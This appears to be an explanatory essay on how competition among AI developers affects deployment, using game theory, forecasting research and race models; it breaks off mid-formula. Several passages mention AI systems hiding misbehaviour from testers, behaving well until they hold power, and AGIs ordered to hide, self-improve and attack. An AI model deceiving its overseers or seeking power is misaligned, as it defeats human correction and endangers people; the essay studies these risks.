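# How competition shapes the deployment and use of advanced AI, and why this is hard to study

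## The deployment question and how it differs from technical alignment

Most research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) deals with technical alignment, the problem of building an AI system that tries to do what its developers or operators intend. A smaller body of work deals with what developers and operators will do with the system once they have it. Firms and states compete for customers, investors or military power while they decide how quickly to build advanced AI, when to release it and how much to let it do. That competition can push all of them into choices each would rather avoid, even if every system does exactly what its operator intends.

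Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each own a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, and each system faithfully obeys its owner. Alder's managers must decide whether to sell the system this month or spend another six months finding out how customers might abuse it. They must also decide whether to sell it to everyone or only to a few vetted firms, and whether it may move money or write its successor's code without a person approving each step. Birch and Cedar face the same decisions.

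Making the systems obedient doesn't settle any of this. Alder's system will carry out a hasty plan as faithfully as a careful one, and the best plan for Alder depends on the other two companies. Alder loses little by testing for half a year if Birch and Cedar do the same, but it may lose most of its customers if they don't. The managers could ask their systems for advice, but if all three systems give good advice on how to beat the other two companies, that advice adds to the competitive pressure. The question is hard to study partly because nobody can test in advance how three rival firms will behave, whereas an engineer can test a system for obedience in a laboratory.

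### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people, which is the level of the three systems in the example. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines it more strictly, as AI that is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Deployment means putting a system to work, inside or outside the company that built it. Alder deploys its system on the day its own programmers start relying on it, even if no customer knows it exists. Release is a narrower term for giving outsiders access. Use is whatever people then do with the system.

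A race is a competition that rewards whoever arrives earlier, so every competitor gains from speed. It is not obvious that AI companies are in one. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an early analysis by three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) assume that the first company to arrive gains at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that this may be wrong. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before committing, and some economists argue that they often end up ahead of the pioneers. A race in AI may also have no finish line, in which case the leader would have to keep defending its lead.

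An externality is a cost or benefit of someone's action that falls on others, and that the actor therefore ignores. Askell and colleagues mention Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with a possible brake fault. A brake failure endangers pedestrians as well as customers. The harms from AI may be spread more thinly. If customers of all three companies fill the internet with convincing fakes, and readers stop trusting what they read there, no court could easily work out how much of the damage Alder is responsible for.

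### Two games that call for different policies

Leaving Cedar aside for now, we can assign numbers to Alder's and Birch's preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes the company prefers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the view that one's own country should race to AGI, but they use the same numbers to set out its supporters' reasoning.

| | Birch is cautious | Birch hurries |
|---|---|---|
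| **Alder is cautious** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 4 |
| **Alder hurries** | Alder 4, Birch 0 | Alder 2, Birch 2 |

If Birch waits, Alder gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by waiting. If Birch hurries, Alder gets 2 by hurrying and 0 by waiting. So Alder hurries whatever Birch does. Birch's managers reason in the same way, and both companies end up with 2 when they could have had 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues describe how it would play out in AI. One company cuts its safety work to get ahead, the others cut theirs to catch up, and all of them end up in roughly their old positions with riskier products. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain a lot from speed, don't race to the bottom like this. They think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make established industries bear more of the cost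 of their safety failures. Some prisoner's dilemmas benefit the public, as when a price war hurts the competing firms but lowers prices for their customers.

If haste can cause a disaster large enough to hurt the company that hurried, then hurrying to beat a cautious rival looks less attractive, and so does a race in which both companies hurry.

| | Birch is cautious | Birch hurries |
|---|---|---|
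| **Alder is cautious** | Alder 3, Birch 3 | Alder 0, Birch 2 |
| **Alder hurries** | Alder 2, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

Alder now does better to be cautious if Birch is cautious, but should still hurry if Birch hurries. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can bring down a stag together, but each will go after a hare instead if they doubt the others. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both companies are cautious and one in which both hurry, and which one they reach depends on whether they trust each other to be cautious. If Alder's managers put the chance that Birch will be cautious at *q*, caution is worth 3*q* to Alder and haste is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so caution is the better choice when *q* is above one half. Trust is harder to sustain when Cedar is included again. If one hasty rival is enough to make caution fail, and Alder's managers give Birch and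 Cedar each an independent 70 per cent chance of being cautious, the chance that both will be is 49 per cent, which is below one half, so Alder hurries.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to be careful does little, since each company gains by breaking it. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example with fines or a licence that a hasty company would lose. In the stag hunt, the companies already want to keep the promise and only lack confidence in each other, so inspections or shared test results might be enough without any penalty. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four are entries in the tables: a large shared gain from mutual caution, a small loss for a company that is cautious alone, a small gain from exploiting a cautious rival, and a heavy shared loss if everyone hurries.

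Writers disagree about which table fits AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between states to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a stag hunt, because the race is so dangerous that even a self-interested state would rather cooperate. The classification matters because the paper also argues that no realistic agreement could change the payoffs when states believe their survival is at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the first table and move it partway towards the second. They cut the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because of catastrophic risk, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Racing alone then ties with mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but the slightest doubt about the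 rival's restraint still favours racing, which earns 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their case therefore depends mainly on a further claim, that a country which holds back makes its opponent less likely to race.

If Alder and Birch both think haste is harmless, they may not face a dilemma at all. They may prefer a world in which both hurry to one in which both wait, which leaves them nothing to negotiate. Game theorists call this deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. In a single round, two players earn 2 each if both choose the unsafe option and 1 each if both choose the safe one. Over a whole race, a pair that always plays safe can expect 59 each. A pair that always plays unsafe can expect 68 each, minus the expected loss from the risk that builds up during the race. If the chance of losing everything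 is above about 13 per cent, the expected payoff from unsafe play falls below 59 and the deadlock becomes a dilemma. So people who disagree about how dangerous AI is will also disagree about which game they are in, and one government can see no point in an agreement that another finds obviously sensible.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk used to sort the dangers into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which a person uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out the incentives surrounding both. Their historical example is the European railway network of 1914, which worked as its designers intended and which nobody misused. Its schedules interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped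 cause the First World War and widen it, though others dispute that.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe identify structural risks by imagining a change to one agent. Replacing a malicious user with a decent one, or a careless engineer with a careful one, makes misuse or an accident much less likely. If the risk is structural, changing one agent barely affects it. For example, if a more cautious chief executive takes over at Alder, Birch and Cedar still hurry. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies nearly the same test, and adds that structural risks are a much bigger category and that each one often needs its own remedy.

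Real cases rarely fit neatly into one class. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which commentators at first blamed on the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Competition contributed to this accident, but so did the choices of particular people, which the word "structural" can obscure. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He noted that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in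 particular was at fault.

### The deployment problem

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term "deployment problem" for the question of what a developer should do if it may be on the verge of extremely powerful AI. If it hurries, it may release a system with dangerous aims of its own. Tests may not reveal those aims, because training that penalises bad behaviour can also teach a system to hide it until people can no longer intervene. If the developer waits, someone less careful may deploy a dangerous system first. Even a developer with a powerful and safe system must still deal with everyone building an unsafe one. Karnofsky compared this to a race through a minefield in which any one mine is big enough to endanger all the racers.

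Karnofsky's plan depends on cautious developers being collectively strong enough to contain the incautious ones. He wanted them to share safety techniques widely, guard their systems against theft, make deals that would slow the race, and support government monitoring. Once they trusted a system, he wanted them to use it quickly, for instance to find and fix security holes. Ordinary commercial incentives reward little of this, partly because making a system safe enough to sell may take far less work than making it robustly safe. Even if safety added only about 10 per cent to a project's effort, Karnofsky expected a nerve-wracking time, because many projects might skip that extra work. He also recognised that every developer will find it easy to believe that its own system is the safe one and should go ahead, which weakens his advice.

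Much of the danger in Karnofsky's account still comes from misaligned systems. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a LessWrong post by the alignment researcher Seth Herd, assumes that alignment succeeds and asks what dangers remain. Herd argues that the first AGIs will follow orders, because people who run AGI projects like power and because such an AGI is probably easier to build than one with good values. An owner could use one to prevent anyone else from building more, which people in the field call a pivotal act. But if AI improves fairly gradually, an early AGI will be too weak to do this without serious risk. It would have to sabotage rival projects and then watch for new ones, which could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and its owner may well decide not to try.

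So AGI spreads to more and more owners, any of whom can order a system to hide, build factories, improve itself and prepare an attack. Herd thought that whoever attacked first would probably win. He likened this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players and only one round, so nobody can punish a betrayal later. The nuclear standoff is fairly similar, and humanity has survived it so far, but it involves only nine nuclear powers.

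The main reply, in the discussion under the post, is that two steps in Herd's argument conflict. If the first attacker wins, its attack was a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be that difficult. If they are too difficult, the attacker can't stop others from building new AGI and displacing it, so attacking first doesn't win. One participant accepted this logic but argued that an attack might succeed and still be so bloody that decent owners keep putting it off, which leaves it to the worst ones. This supports a narrower claim than Herd's: the standoff is most dangerous if victory is possible but requires bloodshed that only ruthless owners would accept. Herd offers no evidence that AI will produce that situation, and another commenter doubted that attackers will have so large an advantage in most fields, naming biotechnology as the closest case. After the discussion, Herd revised his forecast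 and came to think that the first groups with AGI would see the danger and probably attempt a pivotal act despite the risk.

One commenter objected that an owner could tell a truly obedient AGI to do the right thing. That is true, but Herd is worried about owners who don't want to. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) goes further and argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but that alignment need not do so in principle.

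### Speed, release and use

Competitors make several separate decisions that Karnofsky and Herd treat as one problem. Alder's managers decide how fast to build by choosing how much to spend on computing power, researchers and testing. They also decide when to release a system and to whom. Alder's customers and staff then decide how to use it. For example, a bank may let it approve loans on its own, or an army may let it choose targets.

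These decisions are separate, so settling one does not settle the others. Alder could build at full speed and release nothing, and it would look cautious to the public while its system was already writing its successor's code. All three companies could keep to a careful release schedule, and their customers, who have competitors of their own, might still hand over one decision after another to AI. Askell and colleagues note that companies that agree on a minimum of safety work have not agreed to stop competing on research. Much of the public argument in 2026 over slowing AI down was about how fast to build it. Building more slowly would give the bank and the army more time, but they would still have the same decisions to make.

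## Why competition over AI is harder to study than alignment

Suppose an alignment researcher wants to know whether a training method makes a model deceive less. She trains one copy of the model with the method, leaves another copy unchanged, and counts how often each lies on the same few thousand tasks in which a lie would earn a better score. Because the copies differ only in training, any gap in the counts comes from either the training or chance, and she can reduce the effect of chance by running more tasks. She will have an answer in days or weeks, and anyone with the model and enough computing power can repeat the test. She can also create the kind of model she wants to study. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from July 2025, one of the projects Karnofsky would like to see is deliberately training models to deceive so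 that researchers can learn how to detect deception.

A colleague of hers wants to know whether a three-month delay by the leading company lowers the risk of catastrophe. Suppose Alder is in the lead. The colleague can observe when each company releases its systems, how Birch and Cedar react, and, if Alder tells him, which faults it finds in the extra months, but he can't vary any of this. Alder's managers decide whether to delay, and they are most likely to do it when a test has alarmed them, so delays will tend to go with dangerous systems and may look harmful in the data even if they help. Nobody can run the same three months again without the delay. He may not get an answer for years, if ever.

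### One history and several companies

Suppose the training method cuts the share of deceptive answers from 10 per cent to 8. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the alignment researcher needs about 3,200 independent answers from each copy, which is a modest job for a computer. Similarly, if Alder's delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8, her colleague needs about 3,200 histories in which Alder waited and another 3,200 in which it didn't. He can't collect that sample because there is only one history to observe.

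He learns very little from it. Suppose he starts out thinking the delay is equally likely to have this effect or no effect. Alder then waits, and no catastrophe follows. The chance of that outcome was 92 per cent if the delay helped and 90 per cent if it didn't, so he should now put the chance that it helped at about 50.5 per cent.

People on either side can also explain away whatever happens. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "all else equal" never holds outside a laboratory. They describe two standard excuses for a failed prediction: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. Someone who predicted disaster if Alder released early can use both. Vague wording also makes failure easier to explain away, because "might happen" can mean any probability from 10 to 90 per cent.

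Another problem with finding a comparison is that Alder's delay changes what Birch and Cedar do, so they can't serve as an untreated group. In the deception experiment, by contrast, training one copy does nothing to the other. The delay can lower or raise the risk, depending on how Birch and Cedar respond. Everyone is probably safer if they use the three months to test their own systems, but if they carry on as before, one of them may arrive first with a less carefully built system.

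Karnofsky, who had joined the AI company Anthropic by the time of the interview, thought many rivals would be delighted if Anthropic announced that it was slowing down, because they don't believe in the risks and would have a better chance of winning. He thought that even if everyone who shared his worries left AI development, progress would slow only slightly. He was less sure how others would react if a company stopped because it suspected its own system was dangerous. They might take the announcement as a credible warning and stop too, or support regulation, or they might laugh and continue. He called this an inherently difficult political judgement and, with no experiment available, said he would ask his policy team and people who knew the other companies.

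### Findings that change behaviour

Predictions about companies can change what the companies do. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, describes an imaginary bank that was sound until its depositors heard that it was insolvent and ruined it by withdrawing their money. Merton contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. In another of his examples, which is closer to competition over AI, two countries believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, and stockpiles grow until the belief helps to bring the war about. Social scientists call it reflexivity when people change their behaviour in response to forecasts and findings about them.

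The stag hunt in the previous section shows how a forecast can make itself come true. In that game, Alder should be cautious if it thinks Birch is more than 50 per cent likely to be cautious. If a respected institute estimates that each company is 40 per cent likely to be cautious, managers at both companies read the estimate and hurry, and the pessimists seem to have been right. If the institute had published 80 per cent, both companies would have waited, and the optimists would have seemed right. How much a forecast changes the companies' behaviour depends on which game they are in, because in the prisoner's dilemma both hurry whatever the estimate.

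Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, breaks the process into steps. Alder believes that Birch is reckless, so Alder hurries, and this makes Birch reckless. Biggs adds that at least some of the people involved must misread the cause and think that Birch was reckless from the start. Without that mistake, the case is more like driving on the left in Britain, where every driver knows they do it only because the others do. The mistake matters because managers who understand why both companies are hurrying may welcome a deal, but those who think Birch is reckless by nature probably won't.

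Biggs distinguishes a belief that created a fact from one that merely reflected it by asking what would have happened if Alder had believed the opposite. Nobody observes that alternative, and in both cases the historical record shows an expectation followed by the expected behaviour. Merton noted that a false prophet will point to the course of events as proof that he was right all along. He also mentioned the reverse, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes behaviour so much that it fails. If a researcher warns that Cedar is about to release something dangerous, and Cedar's managers listen and hold it back, the warning was useful but the forecast is recorded as wrong.

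Economists have a related worry, the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adapt their decisions to the policy in force, so a relation measured under one policy may not hold under another. In the textbook case, unemployment had been lower when inflation was higher, and some economists wrongly inferred that a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. When people expect inflation, they take it into account in their decisions, and the old relation no longer holds.

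Something similar could easily happen with AI companies. Suppose ten years of records show that whenever Alder delays a release, Birch also delays, by about half as long. Birch does this because it takes Alder's delay as a sign that Alder has found something dangerous. A government studies the records and orders Alder to delay its next release by three months, expecting Birch to delay by about six weeks. But Birch has no reason to read a delay on government orders as a sign of danger, so it releases on schedule, and the policy fails even though the records were accurate. Many economists accept the critique, though many others ignore it in their daily work. It doesn't imply that every measured relation will fail to hold when the rules change. But a researcher needs to know why Birch delays before using the records to advise a government, and the release dates alone don't show why.

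### Missing facts and disputed goals

In 1980, David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a problem with waiting for better evidence. While a technology is young, people can control it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they can see those effects, control is "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The usual explanation for the early ignorance, given in the law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that a young technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only after people have built it into products, spread it widely and made it part of economic life.

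The bank from the previous section, which lets Alder's system approve loans, is a good example. When only one bank does this, a regulator sees a few odd decisions and no pattern. Ten years later, all the banks do it and the loan officers have found other work. The regulator may now see a pattern, but can't simply tell the banks to go back to the old way. Competition makes this worse, because a bank that waits for evidence may lose customers to one that doesn't. Collingridge proposed ways to respond, such as keeping several technical options open. Genus and Stirling complain that the many writers who cite his dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his work.

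The question about Alder's delay also concerns systems that do not exist yet, or that have existed too briefly for anyone to study how companies use them to compete. We can't use figures on how firms adopt customer-service software to estimate what a three-month lead is worth once a system can write its own successor. The lead might be worth nearly everything if it keeps growing, or very little if competitors can copy the result within weeks.

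Other facts exist but are secret. The most important is the size of Alder's lead. If Alder is eight months ahead, it can wait three months and still be first, but if it is only two weeks ahead, the same delay would put Birch first. Alder may have been secretly using its best system internally for a long time, and it has a good reason to hide this from Birch. It also has a reason to publish its reassuring test results and withhold the others. People who know more usually have a stake in the matter. Karnofsky, for example, sees far more than an outsider can, but his wife co-founded Anthropic, and his interviewers acknowledged that nobody could regard him as independent.

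Even with complete information, people would disagree about what counts as a good outcome. Hardly anyone objects to a model that deceives less, but people would disagree about Alder's delay. If the delay gives Alder time to make its system safe, and Alder then uses that system to stop everyone else from building one, some people would call that a rescue and others would call it the catastrophe they were trying to prevent. The delay may also hold back new medicines, and people differ over how much extra safety would justify that. Karnofsky suspected that some developers would gladly accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world in return for a 10 per cent chance of building the most successful business in history. This is speculation about other people's motives, but a developer with those preferences would reach a different decision from everyone else on the same evidence.

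### How good is strategic judgement?

Managers and governments have to decide anyway, and without experiments they rely on the judgement of people who know the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years measuring how good such judgement is in politics and economics, and his 2005 book reported on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, describes the method. Experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock gave each expert two scores. The calibration score was high if, for example, events that the expert rated at 10 per cent happened about 10 per cent of the time. The discrimination score was high if the expert gave large probabilities to things that happened and small ones to things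 that didn't.

The experts typically had a doctorate and an average of 12 years' experience. Their forecasts were barely more accurate than a rule that gives each outcome one chance in three. They were no more accurate in their own specialities than outside them, although expertise made them more confident. They easily beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but did worse than a simple rule of predicting that recent trends would continue, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models.

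Tetlock found that foxes, who piece together many small ideas and distrust grand theories, were more accurate than hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. When events surprised them, foxes shifted their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory requires, against 19 per cent for hedgehogs. But foxes were more prone to error when Tetlock divided the question of whether Canada would break up into many branching stories about elections, referendums and recessions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 for foxes, because each story seemed plausible on its own. Anyone who plans for AI with detailed scenarios could overestimate their probabilities in the same way.

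Popular summaries tend to be harsher than the findings. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces an essay Tetlock co-wrote, calls experts "terrible" at prediction. Collins thinks they deserve a little more sympathy. The equal-odds rule could not make absurd guesses because each question had three fixed answers, and the experts probably answered many questions off the top of their heads with nothing at stake. Tetlock and colleagues agree that the study was not designed to bring out anyone's best performance. Tetlock had promised the experts anonymity to get them to take part, so wrong answers could not hurt their public reputations.

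Later results were much better. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which five teams forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers, won. Its best method was on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of its daily forecasts, and it beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60 per cent. Training improved accuracy by about 10 per cent, and working in teams or prediction markets improved it by roughly another 10. Better ways of combining the forecasts added 35 per cent over simple averaging. Each year the project put its top 2 per cent of forecasters into special teams, and they kept their advantage the following year, so they hadn't just been lucky.

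This is good evidence that people can learn to forecast when they get regular scores. But according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most of the questions concerned events between a month and a year away. A tournament can score the forecast that Birch will release a new system by June, but not the claim that the world would have been safer if Alder had waited, because that claim compares what happened with something that didn't.

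Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, makes a similar point about his own profession. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes*, he says that people defer too much to successful technical researchers, himself included, on questions of strategy. Experiments keep correcting a researcher's mistakes in technical work, but a successful researcher can form a bad opinion about the long-term future and never drop it, because the evidence that would change their mind never comes. Strategy also requires knowledge that technical researchers aren't selected for, such as whether governments will take over AI development or how much extra cost companies will accept for safety. Nanda still considers research skill to be evidence of strategic skill, though he calls that evidence weak in one place and moderate in another.

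Nanda bases this on experience, without data on anyone's strategic record, which would be hard to get for the reason he gives. Tetlock's finding that experts did no better in their own fields gives it some indirect support, though his experts forecast politics and economics and were not AI researchers. Nanda advises learning many people's views and combining them, which fits Tetlock's results better than trusting one impressive person. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95 per cent of the individual hedgehogs, and the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70 per cent of the individual foxes. But averaging removes errors only when people make different ones. Nanda observes that people's opinions about AI often just reflect whom they talk to most, and people who talk mostly to each other can share a mistake.

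### How much of the contrast survives

The alignment researcher at the start of this section got her answer quickly, but it covered only one model and a few thousand tasks. She wants to know about more powerful systems in situations that nobody has tested. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky explains why drawing conclusions about such systems from today's tests is so uncertain. A model may only have learned to hide its bad behaviour, or it may behave well while people are in control but stop once it has power over them. Today's models may also be too weak to show the behaviour that matters, which would make studying them like testing human medicine only on mice. And systems far beyond human ability may not resemble anything that researchers have seen.

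Karnofsky imagines an executive whose chart shows worrying incidents falling almost to zero as the models improve. A colleague answers that the models may simply have become better at not getting caught. The chart fits both explanations. A fall in the deception experiment from 10 per cent to 8, or to zero, would also fit both. A model is a little like the companies that read forecasts about themselves, because it may behave differently when someone is studying it. Psychologists have long had this problem with people. Biggs mentions a caffeine experiment in which researchers gave one group a placebo and told them so, yet a third of that group still believed they had taken caffeine.

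Alignment research also used to have far less feedback than it has now. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, Karnofsky thinks the work was once frustrating and "low feedback" but now offers many concrete projects with clear goals. He named 39, including some that are not technical. The change came partly because researchers can now train a misbehaving model and test whether a remedy works on it, whereas earlier they could mostly only theorise. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes a related move by Nanda's team, from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to "empirically testable proxy tasks" on today's models. These tasks give quick feedback on the proxy, but researchers must still judge whether success on it will protect anyone from a future system, and Nanda finds that kind of judgement very hard.

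A shortage of feedback need not be permanent, and research on competition already gets some. Karnofsky helped develop responsible scaling policies, in which an AI company states what protections it will apply once its systems reach certain abilities. He wanted companies to publish early versions and revise them often. By 2025, he had learned that outsiders often treated a revision as a betrayal, which he had not foreseen. This feedback was useful for correcting a strategic plan, but it took about two years to arrive and came from a handful of companies that all knew what the others were doing.

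Social scientists have found ways to learn about causes when they can't run an experiment. One is to look for a historical accident that resembles an experiment. Biggs gives the example of Charles Ponzi, who promised investors in Boston a 50 per cent return in 45 days. His scheme created no value, so its early payouts must have resulted from the investors' belief in it. Another method is to follow many cases over time. Researchers in Michigan recorded pupils' results, then their teachers' expectations, then the pupils' later results, and could estimate how much the expectations contributed. Economic historians check whether a bank's finances would have predicted its failure. If they wouldn't, a self-fulfilling panic becomes a plausible explanation. For single cases, researchers can use synthetic control, which compares a country or firm that adopted a policy with a combination of similar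 ones that didn't. This method requires that the policy didn't affect the others, and Alder's rivals don't meet that condition.

With these methods the colleague can answer parts of his question. Alder's engineers can count how many more faults they find in three extra months. Over many releases, he can record whether Birch and Cedar slow down or speed up after a delay, and ask their managers why, if the companies will talk to him. He can't observe how the order of arrival and the amount of testing beforehand change the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The alignment researcher has the same gap between her tasks and the systems she fears, so neither of them can test the final question directly. But the questions leading up to it are easier for her to study, because she can copy her subject, change one thing and try again next week. The colleague has only a few companies to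 study, and they watch one another, keep their most useful figures secret and may read his results before deciding what to do.

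## Mathematical models of developers racing each other

A mathematical model can give the outcome both with and without Alder's three-month delay, a comparison that the historical record doesn't provide. The modeler specifies what each developer wants, what each can do and where the danger comes from, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Nobody has the data to check most of the assumptions, so it is very important to know which assumption produces which conclusion.

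### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later authors still build on. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and a number μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

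Suppose only Alder and Birch compete, both know that Alder is ahead by *D*, and Alder chooses safety *s*. Birch can overtake only if its own safety is lower than Alder's by more than *D*, so overtaking is worth slightly less than *s* − *D* to Birch. Letting Alder win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Birch therefore stays behind as long as *s* is no more than *D*/*e*. Alder chooses that level of safety, up to a maximum of 1, and wins, taking only the risk needed to stop Birch from overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, Alder's safety is 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. With enmity of 0.5, its safety is 0.6 and the chance falls to 40 per cent. In the second case, Birch would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to draw level, and letting Alder win is also worth 0.3 to Birch (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try.

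Teams rarely know the size of the lead in advance, so Armstrong and colleagues average over all possible capabilities. They do this for three states of knowledge: no team knows anyone's capability, even its own; each knows only its own; or everyone knows everything. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
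|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the risk, and in this table, so does adding teams. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because they all choose the same level of safety. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut safety to improve their chances. If every team's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were then close to total ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

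More knowledge and more teams usually raise the risk, but each can lower it. With enmity at 0.5, it is safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own, because a team with a comfortable lead can see that it has one. Adding teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

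This model shows how a race could lead a careful team to take risks, but its percentages aren't real-world estimates. It assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once, can't react to the other teams, and loses one unit of speed for every unit of safety.

### Adding time, computing power and learning

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces the single choice with a period of months, which Gan calls the takeoff. The takeoff begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, written *F*, rises from 0 to 1 during the takeoff.

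Each lab divides its computing power *K* among customers, capability research (share *x*) and safety research (share *s*). At full speed these get 45, 50 and 5 per cent. *K* doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Capability then grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × √(*xK*)

The square root means that four times the computing power only doubles the pace. The factor φ rises tenfold over the takeoff, because better AI speeds up AI research. Meanwhile the lab accumulates safety knowledge *S*:

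d*S*/d*t* = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(*s*/0.05)] per month

At full speed the bracket equals 1, so a year adds about 1.03 to *S*. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power. The hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and *k* is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A year of safety research reduces both to about 36 per cent of what they would otherwise be. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), where *H* is the total hazard over the whole takeoff. A probability of 75 per cent corresponds to an *H* of 1.39.

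A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it is also exposed for longer to the danger of its existing systems. If safety research produced no new knowledge, delay would only lengthen that exposure, and even labs that fully coordinated would have no reason to slow down.

For a lab that keeps its research share constant and its safety share at 5 per cent, Gan derives an exact formula for the length *T* of the takeoff in months. With these numbers it becomes

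2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

At full speed, *x* is 0.5 and *T* is 18. If a lab halves its research share to 0.25, the square root becomes 1.41 and the last bracket is 1.83, so the right-hand side is 1 + 2.59 = 3.59. This equals 2 to the power 1.84, so the arrival time is 12 × 1.84 = 22.1 months. Halving research delays arrival by only about four months because the lab's computing power keeps growing in the meantime.

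### Why the labs race and how much a common rule changes

Three labs with this technology compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by the same factor, and a full year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 per cent if all three were level. The prize is half of the three labs' combined potential gain, and a catastrophe at any lab leaves all three with nothing.

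Gan measures the benefit of delay by the "value of a month", the amount by which one more month lowers the total hazard *H*. If all three labs must follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they accept another month whenever it lowers *H* by at least 0.0025, which is the monthly discount rate *r*. A lab on its own demands more:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

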